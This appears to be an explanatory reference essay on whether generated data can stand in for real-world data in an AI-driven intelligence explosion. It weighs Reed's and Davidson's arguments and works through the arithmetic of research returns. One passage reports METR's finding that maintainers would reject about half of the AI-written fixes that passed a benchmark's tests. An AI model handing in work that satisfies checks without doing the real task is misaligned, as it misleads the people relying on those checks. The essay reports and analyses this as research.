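Formal mathematics comes closest to the ideal. A proof checker is a small program that tests every step, so f is close to zero, and rejected attempts waste only compute. The remaining risk is that the formal statement doesn't match what the mathematician meant. Code with strong tests is nearly as good, though f is the share of faulty programs that pass the tests, which depends on who wrote the tests. According to Epoch AI, extra attempts may also remain useful for longer with code than in most other fields. Maths problems with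 known answers are also easy to check, but someone has to supply the answers, and a wrong argument can produce the right answer.

In most other fields, the developer has to rely on AI judges, people or both. Suppose an AI judge with t at 90% and f at 5% does the first pass, and an expert reads everything it accepts. The expert reads 1.5 items for each good one when one output in ten is good, 6.5 when one in a hundred is good, and 56 when one in a thousand is good. Generation and the first pass need only compute, but the expert's hours per good item rise as the task gets harder, and buying more chips doesn't reduce those hours unless it also leads to a better judge.

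## Which data can no amount of generation supply?

Experts can judge some model outputs by reading them, but in much other work the quality of an attempt shows only in what happens next. A sales pitch is good if the customer buys, and a legal argument is good if the judge accepts it. Tom Reed argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that most valuable work is like this. He is answering forecasts in which AI automates its own research inside a data centre and soon outperforms people at nearly everything. He thinks the practice this would take can come only from slow and expensive use in the real economy, not from compute.

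### Reed's argument

Reed claims that AI systems become good at what they practise. A model can beat Stanford law graduates on the bar exam and still be unable to practise law. To show how developers add skills, he cites a company that builds practice environments, which says each one takes an engineer a week and addresses a single failure seen in a leading model. If practice in one area carried over widely to others, Reed would expect AI companies to have demonstrated it by now.

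For most work, though, a model has little to practise on. The web contains a lot of writing about running companies and negotiating, but few step-by-step records of anyone doing either. Code is the main exception, because a program's text is the work itself. Reed gives the example of the card game Dominion, for which a model can write convincing strategy advice because its training rewarded text that looks like good advice. That training does not teach it to win. He compares this with training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess.

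Reed rejects the usual reply that models will become more sample-efficient, because learning more from each example doesn't help when there are no examples. He guesses that if the internet had never existed, developers of AI coding would have needed tens of billions of hours of human labour to make up for its absence. He says most other work now lacks an equivalent source of data.

If no data exists for a job, somebody has to collect some, but not necessarily a lot. A new employee also starts with no record of doing the job, and learns from explanations, from watching colleagues and from a few weeks of mistakes.

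Reed argues that simulation can't supply the missing data, because an AI that has never seen a task done well can't tell whether its simulated attempts are any good, and because in markets the relevant facts don't exist until people act.

### Fixes that pass the tests

Reed illustrates the trouble with judging by saying that human maintainers would reject almost half of the code changes that AI graders accept. The figure comes from *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. The grader is a set of software tests for each problem, not an AI.

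METR recruited four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, from three of the benchmark's twelve projects. They reviewed 296 AI-written fixes from five models, most of which had passed the tests, and 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They approved only 68% of the human-written fixes, so METR scaled its results to allow for that. After scaling, the maintainers' pass rate for the AI fixes was on average 24 percentage points below the tests' pass rate, and they would have rejected about half of the AI fixes that passed the tests.

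Some of the rejected fixes didn't solve the problem or broke other code, while others were just badly written. METR does not treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do, because they had one attempt and no feedback, and it thinks better prompting could remove many of the faults. Reed also says that developers can raise benchmark scores without maintainers accepting more of the fixes, but METR found both rising. Its evidence that acceptance rose more slowly is weak, and the difference mostly disappears when the comparison includes only models that were the best available when released.

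So even in software, where checking is easiest, tests miss part of what people want. But four reviewers were enough to measure how much the tests missed, which suggests that a developer might need only a little human judgement to correct its own checks. The reviewers' judgement was also noisy, since the maintainers rejected about a third of the fixes their projects had accepted.

### Facts that don't exist yet

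Reed calls his market argument Hayekian, after the economist Friedrich Hayek, though he notes that Ludwig von Mises made the point first. Millions of people reveal their preferences by what they buy, and often nobody, including the buyers, could have listed those preferences beforehand, so a simulator can't look them up. The data processing inequality supports the same conclusion.

Reed compares this with Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks planning for each game, and his plans fail within minutes once the other players start to move. Someone still wins, though the winner couldn't simulate the game either. Human founders, generals and salespeople face the same limit as an AI, and an AI that learns quickly after it starts could do better than they do.

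The important factor is then how long real-world results take to appear. An online shop can compare two versions of a page in an afternoon, but a company that opens a factory may wait years to learn whether it was a good idea.

### Work that nobody can replay

In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, interviewer and essayist Dwarkesh Patel asks why models have improved more slowly at using computers than at coding, although a program can easily check whether an online order went through. Part of his answer is that a developer can copy a code repository a thousand times and let a thousand agents try the same problem, but can't send a thousand agents through the same Amazon checkout because Amazon would block them. Patel calls the property that the checkout lacks "grindability".

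Developers can get around this for computer use by building copies of common websites and applications. This is laborious now, but AI may soon do it well. Patel doubts that the same method will work for building a business or winning an election. Each attempt takes months or years, and no one can rerun it with one decision changed to see whether that decision mattered.

Where developers can't replay a task, they pay people to demonstrate it. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel says each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write examples and scoring guides and explain their reasoning. He cites job adverts for specialists who turn old documents into polished Word files. Peter McIntyre, a supplier of practice environments, has had difficulty hiring enough experts for them. He also told Transformer that recordings of experts doing their normal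 jobs are probably too unstructured for current training methods to use directly.

### A learner that needs less

In a September 2026 essay for Forethought, Davidson agrees that AI will need real data but disputes how much. He expects AI researchers inside the data centre to invent a learning algorithm at least as sample-efficient as people, perhaps by improving how models learn within a single session or by searching for new methods. An AI using that algorithm could then learn each job from about as much experience as a person needs.

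Davidson says training algorithms generalise well even though the networks they train generalise badly, so an algorithm developed on digital tasks could work outside them. AlphaZero's algorithm learned both chess and Go, although a network trained on chess can't play Go. The Transformer, an architecture designed for text, also works for images and for controlling robots.

Mechanize's *Sweatshop data is over* draws a different lesson from the same family of systems. AlphaGo Zero took more compute to train than the language model GPT-3 but could only play Go, while GPT-3 could write essays and code because it had learned from language. Davidson could agree with this, because it is a claim about trained networks.

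Davidson's own examples have a different weakness. AlphaZero had exact rules for each game and could play as many games as its training required. Developers who applied the Transformer to images had huge numbers of images. These cases show that an algorithm that needs a lot of data can move to another field that has a lot. Davidson's argument requires sample efficiency itself to carry over to fields with little data, and his only example of that is people.

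Davidson and Reed both use human learning to support their opposing views. Davidson notes that evolution shaped the human learning algorithm for life on the savanna, yet it also works for string theory. Reed notes that evolution had a varied set of real problems to select on. Both are right, but the transfer Davidson needs runs in the opposite direction. People went from messy physical problems to abstract ones, whereas an algorithm developed in a data centre would have to go from tidy digital problems to messy physical ones.

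Bigger models won't supply the missing efficiency. Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as many. In the Chinchilla formula, an infinitely large model has no A term, so the B term can roughly double for the same loss. With β at 0.35, that cuts the text needed by a factor of 2^(1/0.35), or about seven. (Patel gets about ten, using the constants from the original paper.)

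Better algorithms would have to close the remaining gap, and their record is modest. For the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and a co-author trained small models, pairing public model designs with public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better text cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. The runs used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, and some design improvements help only at larger scales. The experiment also measured compute rather than sample efficiency. Still, the results don't suggest that algorithms have been closing a gap of 50,000.

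A more promising method uses compute to learn more from a small amount of real experience. EfficientZero, a game-playing system, learned Atari games from about two hours of play each and would probably beat a human novice with the same practice, according to Patel. For every real step, it played dozens of simulated games using a model of the game learned from real play. Patel thinks language models might do something similar with their experience at work, though he calls the idea speculative because the world is much harder to model than an Atari game. If it works, generated data would help models learn more from real data but wouldn't replace it.

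### Choosing an algorithm without real tasks

Reed anticipates the reply about better learners and asks how automated researchers could tell that one learning algorithm was better than another without a varied set of real problems to test them on.

Davidson's answer is to develop the algorithm on some digital tasks and then test it on very different ones, such as accounting software, World of Warcraft and badly designed government systems, along with a few real tasks. An algorithm that handles all of these has probably not specialised in any of them. But a developer can reset digital tests and score them immediately, which isn't possible for much real work. The developer could remove some of these advantages by allowing only one attempt per task or delaying the score, but would have to guess which other differences matter.

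Choosing between algorithms also takes far less real data than training a model does. A developer would need nearly 400 real trials of each algorithm to distinguish one that learns 50% of new jobs to a useful standard from one that learns 60%, under the usual statistical conventions (a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference). If the success rates are 20% and 60%, about 20 trials of each are enough. An AI company could arrange that many, particularly in its own offices.

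The delay is harder to avoid. If each trial takes six months, a developer who runs all 400 at once still waits six months. Ten rounds of improving and retesting the algorithm would take five years. Reed's question therefore matters much more where outcomes are slow than where a week of work shows whether the learner is any good.

### 300 years in four months

To collect the data, Davidson proposes that 1,000 people in each job wear cameras and record their screens. Four months of recording would give an AI about 300 years of experience in each job.

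At 2,000 working hours a year, this comes to about 670,000 hours. Patel says that developers have already collected millions of hours of robot demonstrations, but that robots still can't do complex, open-ended tasks. With today's algorithms, Davidson's recordings would probably be too few, at least for physical work, so the plan depends on developing the sample-efficient learner first.

No single recording in the 300 years is longer than four months, either. A thousand recordings of drug developers would cover every stage of the work, but none would follow a drug from the first decision to the trial result. Old documents can link some early choices to their outcomes. But the records needed to learn a skill such as running a company over decades take decades to make, however many people wear cameras.

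Reed considered a similar project for Transformer, with cameras on every employee of the chipmaker TSMC. He suspected that the first months of recordings wouldn't work, that researchers would then need time to learn how to use this data, and that such problems would add several years to takeoff. Self-driving cars are the best precedent for his side. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that they took decades to develop, while AlphaZero took hours, because safety limits how quickly each new version can learn on the road.

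Companies may also refuse to take part. Many rely on knowledge their competitors lack, and AI firms currently win business customers by promising never to train on their data. Davidson thinks an AI company could pay more for the data than its owner could earn from it, or train a private model that works only for that owner, though private models would learn more slowly than one trained on everyone's data. He admits that managers and staff might still resist, but expects competition to overcome their resistance. He guesses that AI would learn most work in competitive industries within a year of a software intelligence explosion. Reed concludes instead that data owners have more power than they realise and should use it.

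### Price, delay or limit

Money can fill some of these gaps. If a recorded worker costs $100,000 a year, Davidson's project costs about $33 million per job, or $33 billion for a thousand jobs. The latter is comparable to what the largest AI companies spend on compute. A compute-only model can roughly represent this cost by subtracting it from the chip budget.

A delay has no fixed equivalent in FLOP, because it sets a developer back further the faster compute is growing. If compute grows fourfold a year, a four-month wait is equivalent to losing a factor of 1.6 in compute. At the 1.3 orders of magnitude a year that Davidson expected in 2023 for effective compute during takeoff, the same wait is equivalent to losing a factor of 2.7. A forecaster therefore has to model the delay as time.

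The only data that no generator can supply is data about choices people haven't made yet. Its replacement value v is zero, however much the developer spends. Reed concludes that superintelligence has to wait for deployment, not that it is impossible. He allows that an AI company could build its own factories and record its own workers, which would again take money and time. He credits Herbie Bradley with the point that jobs may change in response to AI, in which case the data would go out of date and developers would have to keep collecting it.

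How much this matters depends on what a model is meant to forecast. A model of AI research alone can most safely leave out data coverage, because AI companies own the workplace and can study every failure there, though Davidson concedes that gaps in the data might significantly delay automating even that. In his 2023 framework, takeoff ends only when AI could readily do every cognitive task, and the last tasks to be automated are likely to be those with the fewest records and results that take longest to appear.

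## What would the cost of generating data do to the speed of takeoff?

Even if generating the data needed to automate AI research takes only compute, the compute required could slow a software intelligence explosion. It might only lengthen the explosion or might stop it from accelerating, depending on how much the explosion would accelerate otherwise.

### When progress speeds itself up

Forecasters measure the strength of the feedback with r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort (all the work ever done on the problem) doubles. If r is 2, doubling cumulative effort makes software four times as efficient. If r is 0.5, cumulative effort has to quadruple to double efficiency.

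Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Each doubling of software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. But ideas get harder to find, so the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one. With twice the researchers on the job,

time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

Progress accelerates only if each doubling needs less than twice the research of the one before. At r = 1.2, the next doubling needs 1.78 times the research and takes 0.89 times as long. At r = 1 it takes as long as the last, and below 1 it takes longer, so progress slows.

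### What r might be

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields of AI research. The central values lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90% intervals are wide (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21), and two of them include values below 1. From the averages, Chan and colleagues calculate that each doubling would take 76% as long as the last. If the first took 4.5 months, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about 17 months.

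The formula above gives a slower acceleration for the same averages. With r at about 1.4, each doubling takes 82% as long as the last, and the tenfold rise takes about 23 months. The results differ because the averages imply that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas the formula assumes twice as fast.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, assumes that researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work, so doubling their number at most doubles the pace. He also splits r into efficiency returns, which measure how quickly a given set of chips can do more of the research that AI already does, and capability returns, which measure how quickly AI takes over the tasks that only people can do. Both have to exceed 1, because efficiency gains alone are limited by the tasks that still need people, and capability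 gains alone spread the same chips over more tasks.

His central estimates are 3.45 for capability returns (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency returns (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations. The share rises from 0% in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress to 85% in the fifth with the fastest. The model covers only the chips that run AI researchers, so any shortage of chips for training or experiments would be an additional constraint.

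In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) put r at about 1, because by their estimates software efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year. On their rough calibration, for AI progress to sustain its own acceleration, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, would have to raise research productivity by 15%. Anthropic's engineers have reported a fourfold speed-up from using Claude over a period in which the index rose by about 16 points, or about 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, but that the gain per point is rising.

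Chan and colleagues give reasons why these estimates of r may be too high or too low. Compute grew quickly over the years studied, so some of the gains attributed to software may have depended on more chips. The estimates also measure training efficiency, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on inference efficiency. But the estimates could be too low, because most leave out improvements made after pretraining and because a few very capable researchers may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones.

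Uncounted generation compute would bias r upwards too. Over a period of steady growth, r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Suppose measured efficiency triples in a year while the generation ratio rises from 0 to 0.2. True efficiency then rises only 2.5 times, so its growth rate is about a sixth lower than measured, which would reduce an r of 1.2 to 1.0. A small error in accounting for synthetic data could therefore change whether a forecast includes an explosion.

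### Better data than people can supply

In his Forethought essay, Davidson argues that problems with the quality and coverage of data would slow an explosion. He doesn't expect a shortage of quantity to do so, because training runs on a fixed stock of chips couldn't take in ever more tokens, and researchers can use the same data in every experiment.

He describes a "human-quality ceiling", the best data that a developer can readily get from human experts or from things people have built. Examples are an expert's recorded demonstration of how to design an experiment, or a practice environment in which a model has to rebuild a complex program that people wrote. Past improvements moved data towards this ceiling by filtering out text far below it and using rewriting to produce more text close to it. Developers now pay for data very near the ceiling. For example, OpenAI has reportedly hired more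 than 100 former investment bankers, at about $150 an hour, to build financial models as training examples.

Above the ceiling there is no data left to collect, so an AI has to generate better data itself, for instance by thinking about a demonstration for much longer than it normally would. Epoch AI expected this kind of generation to take about as much compute as training, not counting the compute used for discarded output.

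Davidson expects generating data to work, because people already write practice tasks that they can check but couldn't solve, though he expects it to be harder than collecting data. He admits that the effect may be small, since many fields have been nearing the limit of their available data for some time and software progress there may not have slowed. He does not measure this.

Davidson also considers the opposite effect. If data gets steadily harder to improve as it approaches the ceiling, that drag has already slowed past software progress. The drag would end once data passed the ceiling, and r would rise. He thinks a single jump in difficulty is more likely, because making data from scratch is a different kind of work from extracting it.

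### New techniques without a textbook

Davidson's other slowdown concerns what AIs doing AI research know about their field. He says an explosion starts when a company would make as much research progress with only its AIs as with only its human researchers. The AIs would reach that point through their numbers, speed and broad knowledge, but would still need far more examples than a person to learn something new. They know today's methods well because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about them.

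If the AIs then invent something as important as the Transformer, there won't be a similar body of writing about it. They might be worse at using their own invention than at using the methods it replaced, and the company's AI workforce could again become worse than its human one. Adding a paper about the method to the next model's training data wouldn't help much, because current models learn a concept from seeing it in many different contexts. The AIs would also have to write all the tutorials, worked examples and programs, which would take compute that AI research doesn't use for this today. A company could avoid this by passing over promising new methods, but that would also slow it down.

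Davidson calls this the paradigm tax and describes it in two ways. In his summary, AI companies face it with every new paradigm, because each one arrives without a body of writing. In his detailed argument, it is the one-time work of developing models that can learn new concepts from little material, after which the problem disappears.

### Is the handicap the same at every stage?

Davidson concludes that neither problem would stop an explosion from accelerating. Losing the supply of human data makes the first stage beyond human-level AI harder to reach, but it makes the next stage harder by about the same proportion. In an example from a footnote to the Forethought essay, an explosion that would have taken four months to reach somewhat superhuman AI and one more month to reach superintelligence might instead take six months and then one and a half. The second stage would still be four times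 as fast as the first. Davidson would be surprised if the slowdowns made the explosion take more than twice as long.

The calculations in the rest of this section are this reference's own unless a source is cited. The data cost is the factor by which data needs multiply the compute required to double software efficiency. If that factor is 1.5 for every doubling, it cancels out of the ratio between the time one doubling takes and the time the next takes. At r = 1.2, each doubling still takes 0.89 times as long as the one before, so Davidson's conclusion follows from his assumption.

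Progress would still appear to stall when the handicap arrived, and an outside observer could easily mistake this for the end of the explosion. Suppose the first three doublings take 1, 0.89 and 0.79 units of time, and a 50% handicap begins with the fourth. The next three take 1.06, 0.94 and 0.84. Progress takes three or four doublings to regain its earlier pace, or about two if r is 1.5.

If the data cost factor instead grows by the same percentage at every doubling, the time ratio is multiplied by one plus that growth rate, and the acceleration disappears once the rate exceeds 2^(1 − 1/r) − 1.

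| r | Time for each doubling, relative to the last | Growth in data cost per doubling that cancels the acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 1.07 (Tadepalli's efficiency returns) | 0.96 | 5% |
| 1.2 (lowest central estimate from Ho and Whitfill) | 0.89 | 12% |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 26% |
| 1.9 (highest central estimate from Ho and Whitfill) | 0.72 | 39% |

At the lower values of r, a modest, gradual rise in the cost of data is enough to end the acceleration. At 1.9, the cost would have to grow about 27-fold over ten doublings to end it.

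The problem might not be visible early in an explosion. Suppose r is 1.2, data takes a fifth of the compute for the first doubling, and the compute needed for data grows 2.5-fold with each doubling while the compute needed for everything else grows 1.78-fold. The first six doublings then take 1, 0.96, 0.95, 0.96, 0.99 and 1.06 units of time. Progress speeds up slightly, levels off and then slows, with data taking more than half of the compute by the sixth doubling.

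### Constant cost or growing cost?

A constant data cost means that each model can write data for its successor as easily as its predecessor wrote data for it. There is some evidence for this. The gain per extra token of reasoning showed no clear trend between 2024 and 2025, so longer reasoning seems to help about as much as it did before. Much AI research can also be checked quickly and with little compute. As Chan and colleagues point out, an AI agent can change a piece of training software, run it and see whether it got faster. Better software also reduces the compute needed for everything, including generating data, so the raw amount of data work can grow a good deal before it takes a larger share of the chips.

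The evidence that generating data will take a growing amount of compute comes mostly from checking outputs and keeping only the good ones. If the share of good outputs falls from one in ten to one in a hundred, each good item takes ten times as much generation. If that happens over ten doublings of software efficiency, a thousandfold gain, the compute needed per good item grows 26% per doubling. Once generation took up most of the compute, this growth would cancel the acceleration at r = 1.5. The share of good outputs needn't fall, since the generator improves too, but the generator has to improve as fast as the standard for its output rises.

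Checking may also become less reliable as AI becomes superhuman. Chan and colleagues warn that people may struggle to write useful demonstrations for superhuman AI, and people would presumably find it as hard to judge the AI's own demonstrations. In the experiments with filtered images, more rounds of generation couldn't improve a model beyond the level of its verifier. An intelligence explosion that depended on human-level judges would face the same limit, unless the judges improved too.

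Another sign of rising costs is a test described by Cunningham and colleagues, in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their results roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human contributors, whose work cost an estimated $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up, kept finding more. The agents were searching for better software rather than writing training data, but Davidson's method for passing the human-quality ceiling also relies on an AI producing something better by spending more compute on it.

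The case for a constant cost is good for the parts of AI research that a machine can score, such as making code run faster. It is weaker for the judgement needed to choose a research direction, which nobody can easily check. Nobody has measured the data cost over several generations of models, so Davidson's claim that the handicap would stay the same is a reasonable guess. If r is near 1.2, the conclusion holds only if that guess is nearly right, but if r is near 1.9, it can hold even if the guess is quite wrong.

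"The same handicap" could also mean the same number of months rather than the same percentage. If every stage had to wait two months for something that more chips couldn't speed up, Davidson's stages of four months and one month would take six and three. The next stage would take two months and a week instead of a week. Stages would still get shorter, but none could take less than two months, so progress would eventually stop accelerating. Long training runs are the most likely source of such waits, since Chan and colleagues note that they can take three months or more. Collecting real-world data also involves waits, but that data matters mainly after the explosion.

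### Competition for chips

In an intelligence explosion, the stock of chips would be nearly fixed, so generating data would compete for them with training models, running experiments and running the AI researchers themselves. If data generation's share rose from 20%, as some forecasters guess, to 40%, the share left for everything else would fall from 80% to 60%, which is a quarter less. If research slowed in proportion, each doubling of software efficiency would take a third longer.

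A single rise of that size doesn't end the acceleration. If it happened all at once with r at 1.2, the next doubling would take 19% longer than the last, and later doublings would get shorter again. If it were spread over three doublings, each would still be slightly shorter than the one before.

The same arithmetic can be applied to Davidson's upper guess. If generation takes 20% of chips at the start and that is already part of the historical trend, its share would have to reach 60% for the explosion to take twice as long. To cancel the acceleration entirely, the share would have to keep rising, reaching about 49% after ten doublings at Tadepalli's r = 1.07, 75% at r = 1.2 and 92% at r = 1.5. These thresholds don't change if AI researchers duplicate each other's work, because duplication equally reduces the benefit of adding researchers and the harm from losing them.

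The share of compute going to a particular use can change quickly. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. They found almost no other public figures on this share, and OpenAI didn't publish the share itself.

### Can research labour replace compute?

The effect of losing chips to data generation depends on whether more AI researchers can make up for fewer experiments. If they can, by designing better experiments or learning more from small ones, the effect is temporary, because the next doubling of software efficiency supplies more researchers.

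If each new idea instead needs a test at close to the scale of the largest models, research can go no faster than the chips can run those tests. Better software doesn't let a company that keeps scaling up its models run more of them, because it reduces the compute a given test needs and makes the full-sized training run more powerful in the same proportion. Giving a quarter of the chips to data generation would then permanently cut the number of tests by a quarter.

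Chan and colleagues report that the limited data available suggests an explosion isn't possible if experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest runs grow. They think it is unclear whether experiments need to scale this way. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and they might get better at it. But small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scales.

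Cunningham and colleagues say that one attempt to measure how far labour can replace compute, using changes in the relative prices of researchers and chips, was inconclusive. They suggest that companies could run experiments that give teams randomly varied amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper method would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

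In a rough calculation, Davidson attributes about half of research progress to labour and half to compute, so ten times the labour speeds up software progress about threefold. With that split, the condition for an explosion is much stricter if r measures the return to labour and chips together, as it does in the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues. Doubling software efficiency with a fixed stock of chips then multiplies research effort by only √2, so r would have to exceed 2 for an explosion.

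### Gains that depend on scale

Davidson's Forethought essay also considers the software gains that depend on large training runs. Without them, software might have improved only half as fast. That would halve r, and half of even the highest central estimate from Ho and Whitfill is 0.95. Davidson accepts that this could very plausibly prevent an explosion, but he counts it as a compute limit rather than a data limit, because the supply of chips grows slowly in a software explosion by definition, however much data there is.

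His guess of one half is close to some measurements by Gundlach and colleagues, which Cunningham and colleagues cite. Pretraining efficiency improved about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the largest scales, so in log terms the growth rate at small scale was about 44% of the rate at the largest. The comparison is loose because a company with a fixed stock of chips would hold its scale constant at a high level, not work at a small one.

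Cunningham and colleagues also explain why the historical pattern might not hold. Researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. If the supply of chips stopped growing, human or AI researchers would have more reason to look for methods that make better use of a fixed budget, as university laboratories already do.

Davidson's label affects how a forecaster should account for synthetic data. A method that works only at scale usually needs more training tokens as well as more chips, and if human text has run out, a developer has to generate those tokens. A forecaster who halves r to allow for scale has already removed the gains that depended on the extra data. Slowing the forecast further to account for generating that data would count the same limit twice.

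### Data as an input of its own

Unlike Davidson's framework and GATE, the model by Cunningham and colleagues includes data as an input that raises AI capabilities, separate from algorithms and training compute. Including data doesn't change the form of their condition for self-sustaining acceleration, but it can shrink the terms. If good data is scarce and nothing can replace it, better algorithms add less and less to what models can do, and the feedback weakens.

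In their extended model, a more capable AI raises economic output or a company's revenue, and some of that money buys more data. The model has no way for chips to produce data directly. It has separate terms for training compute, experiment compute and the inference compute that runs AI researchers, but none for the compute that generates training data.

Adding a compute cost for generating data would change the role of data in the model. A fixed supply of data can only weaken the feedback. If chips can generate data, better software yields more data from the same chips, and the extra data improves the next model, which improves the software further. This adds a feedback loop but takes chips away from the others. Which effect is larger depends on whether the compute cost of data stays constant.

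The calibration leaves out these economic loops, for simplicity and because Cunningham and colleagues expect them to be slower. They found very few estimates of what AI companies spend on data, and suggest piecing some together from suppliers such as Surge AI and Scale AI. They report that some researchers think most past algorithmic progress reduced the need for data, in which case data won't be a bottleneck, while Beren Millidge argues that most of it came from better data. Cunningham and colleagues think that better filtering of web text was probably a one-time gain, and that AI could help design the practice environments that now matter more.

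They also allow that progress might accelerate only in skills that are easy to check. Training methods could improve faster and faster while models' broader abilities lagged for lack of data on other kinds of work. There would then be a real explosion in software efficiency, but it would do little to bring forward the end of takeoff, when AI can do nearly all cognitive work.

In a July 2026 note on an earlier version of the paper, published by METR (2026), two of its authors list data, training compute, inference compute and experiments among the bottlenecks that could make an acceleration fizzle out. They don't find the evidence for any of these bottlenecks overwhelming and conclude that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.
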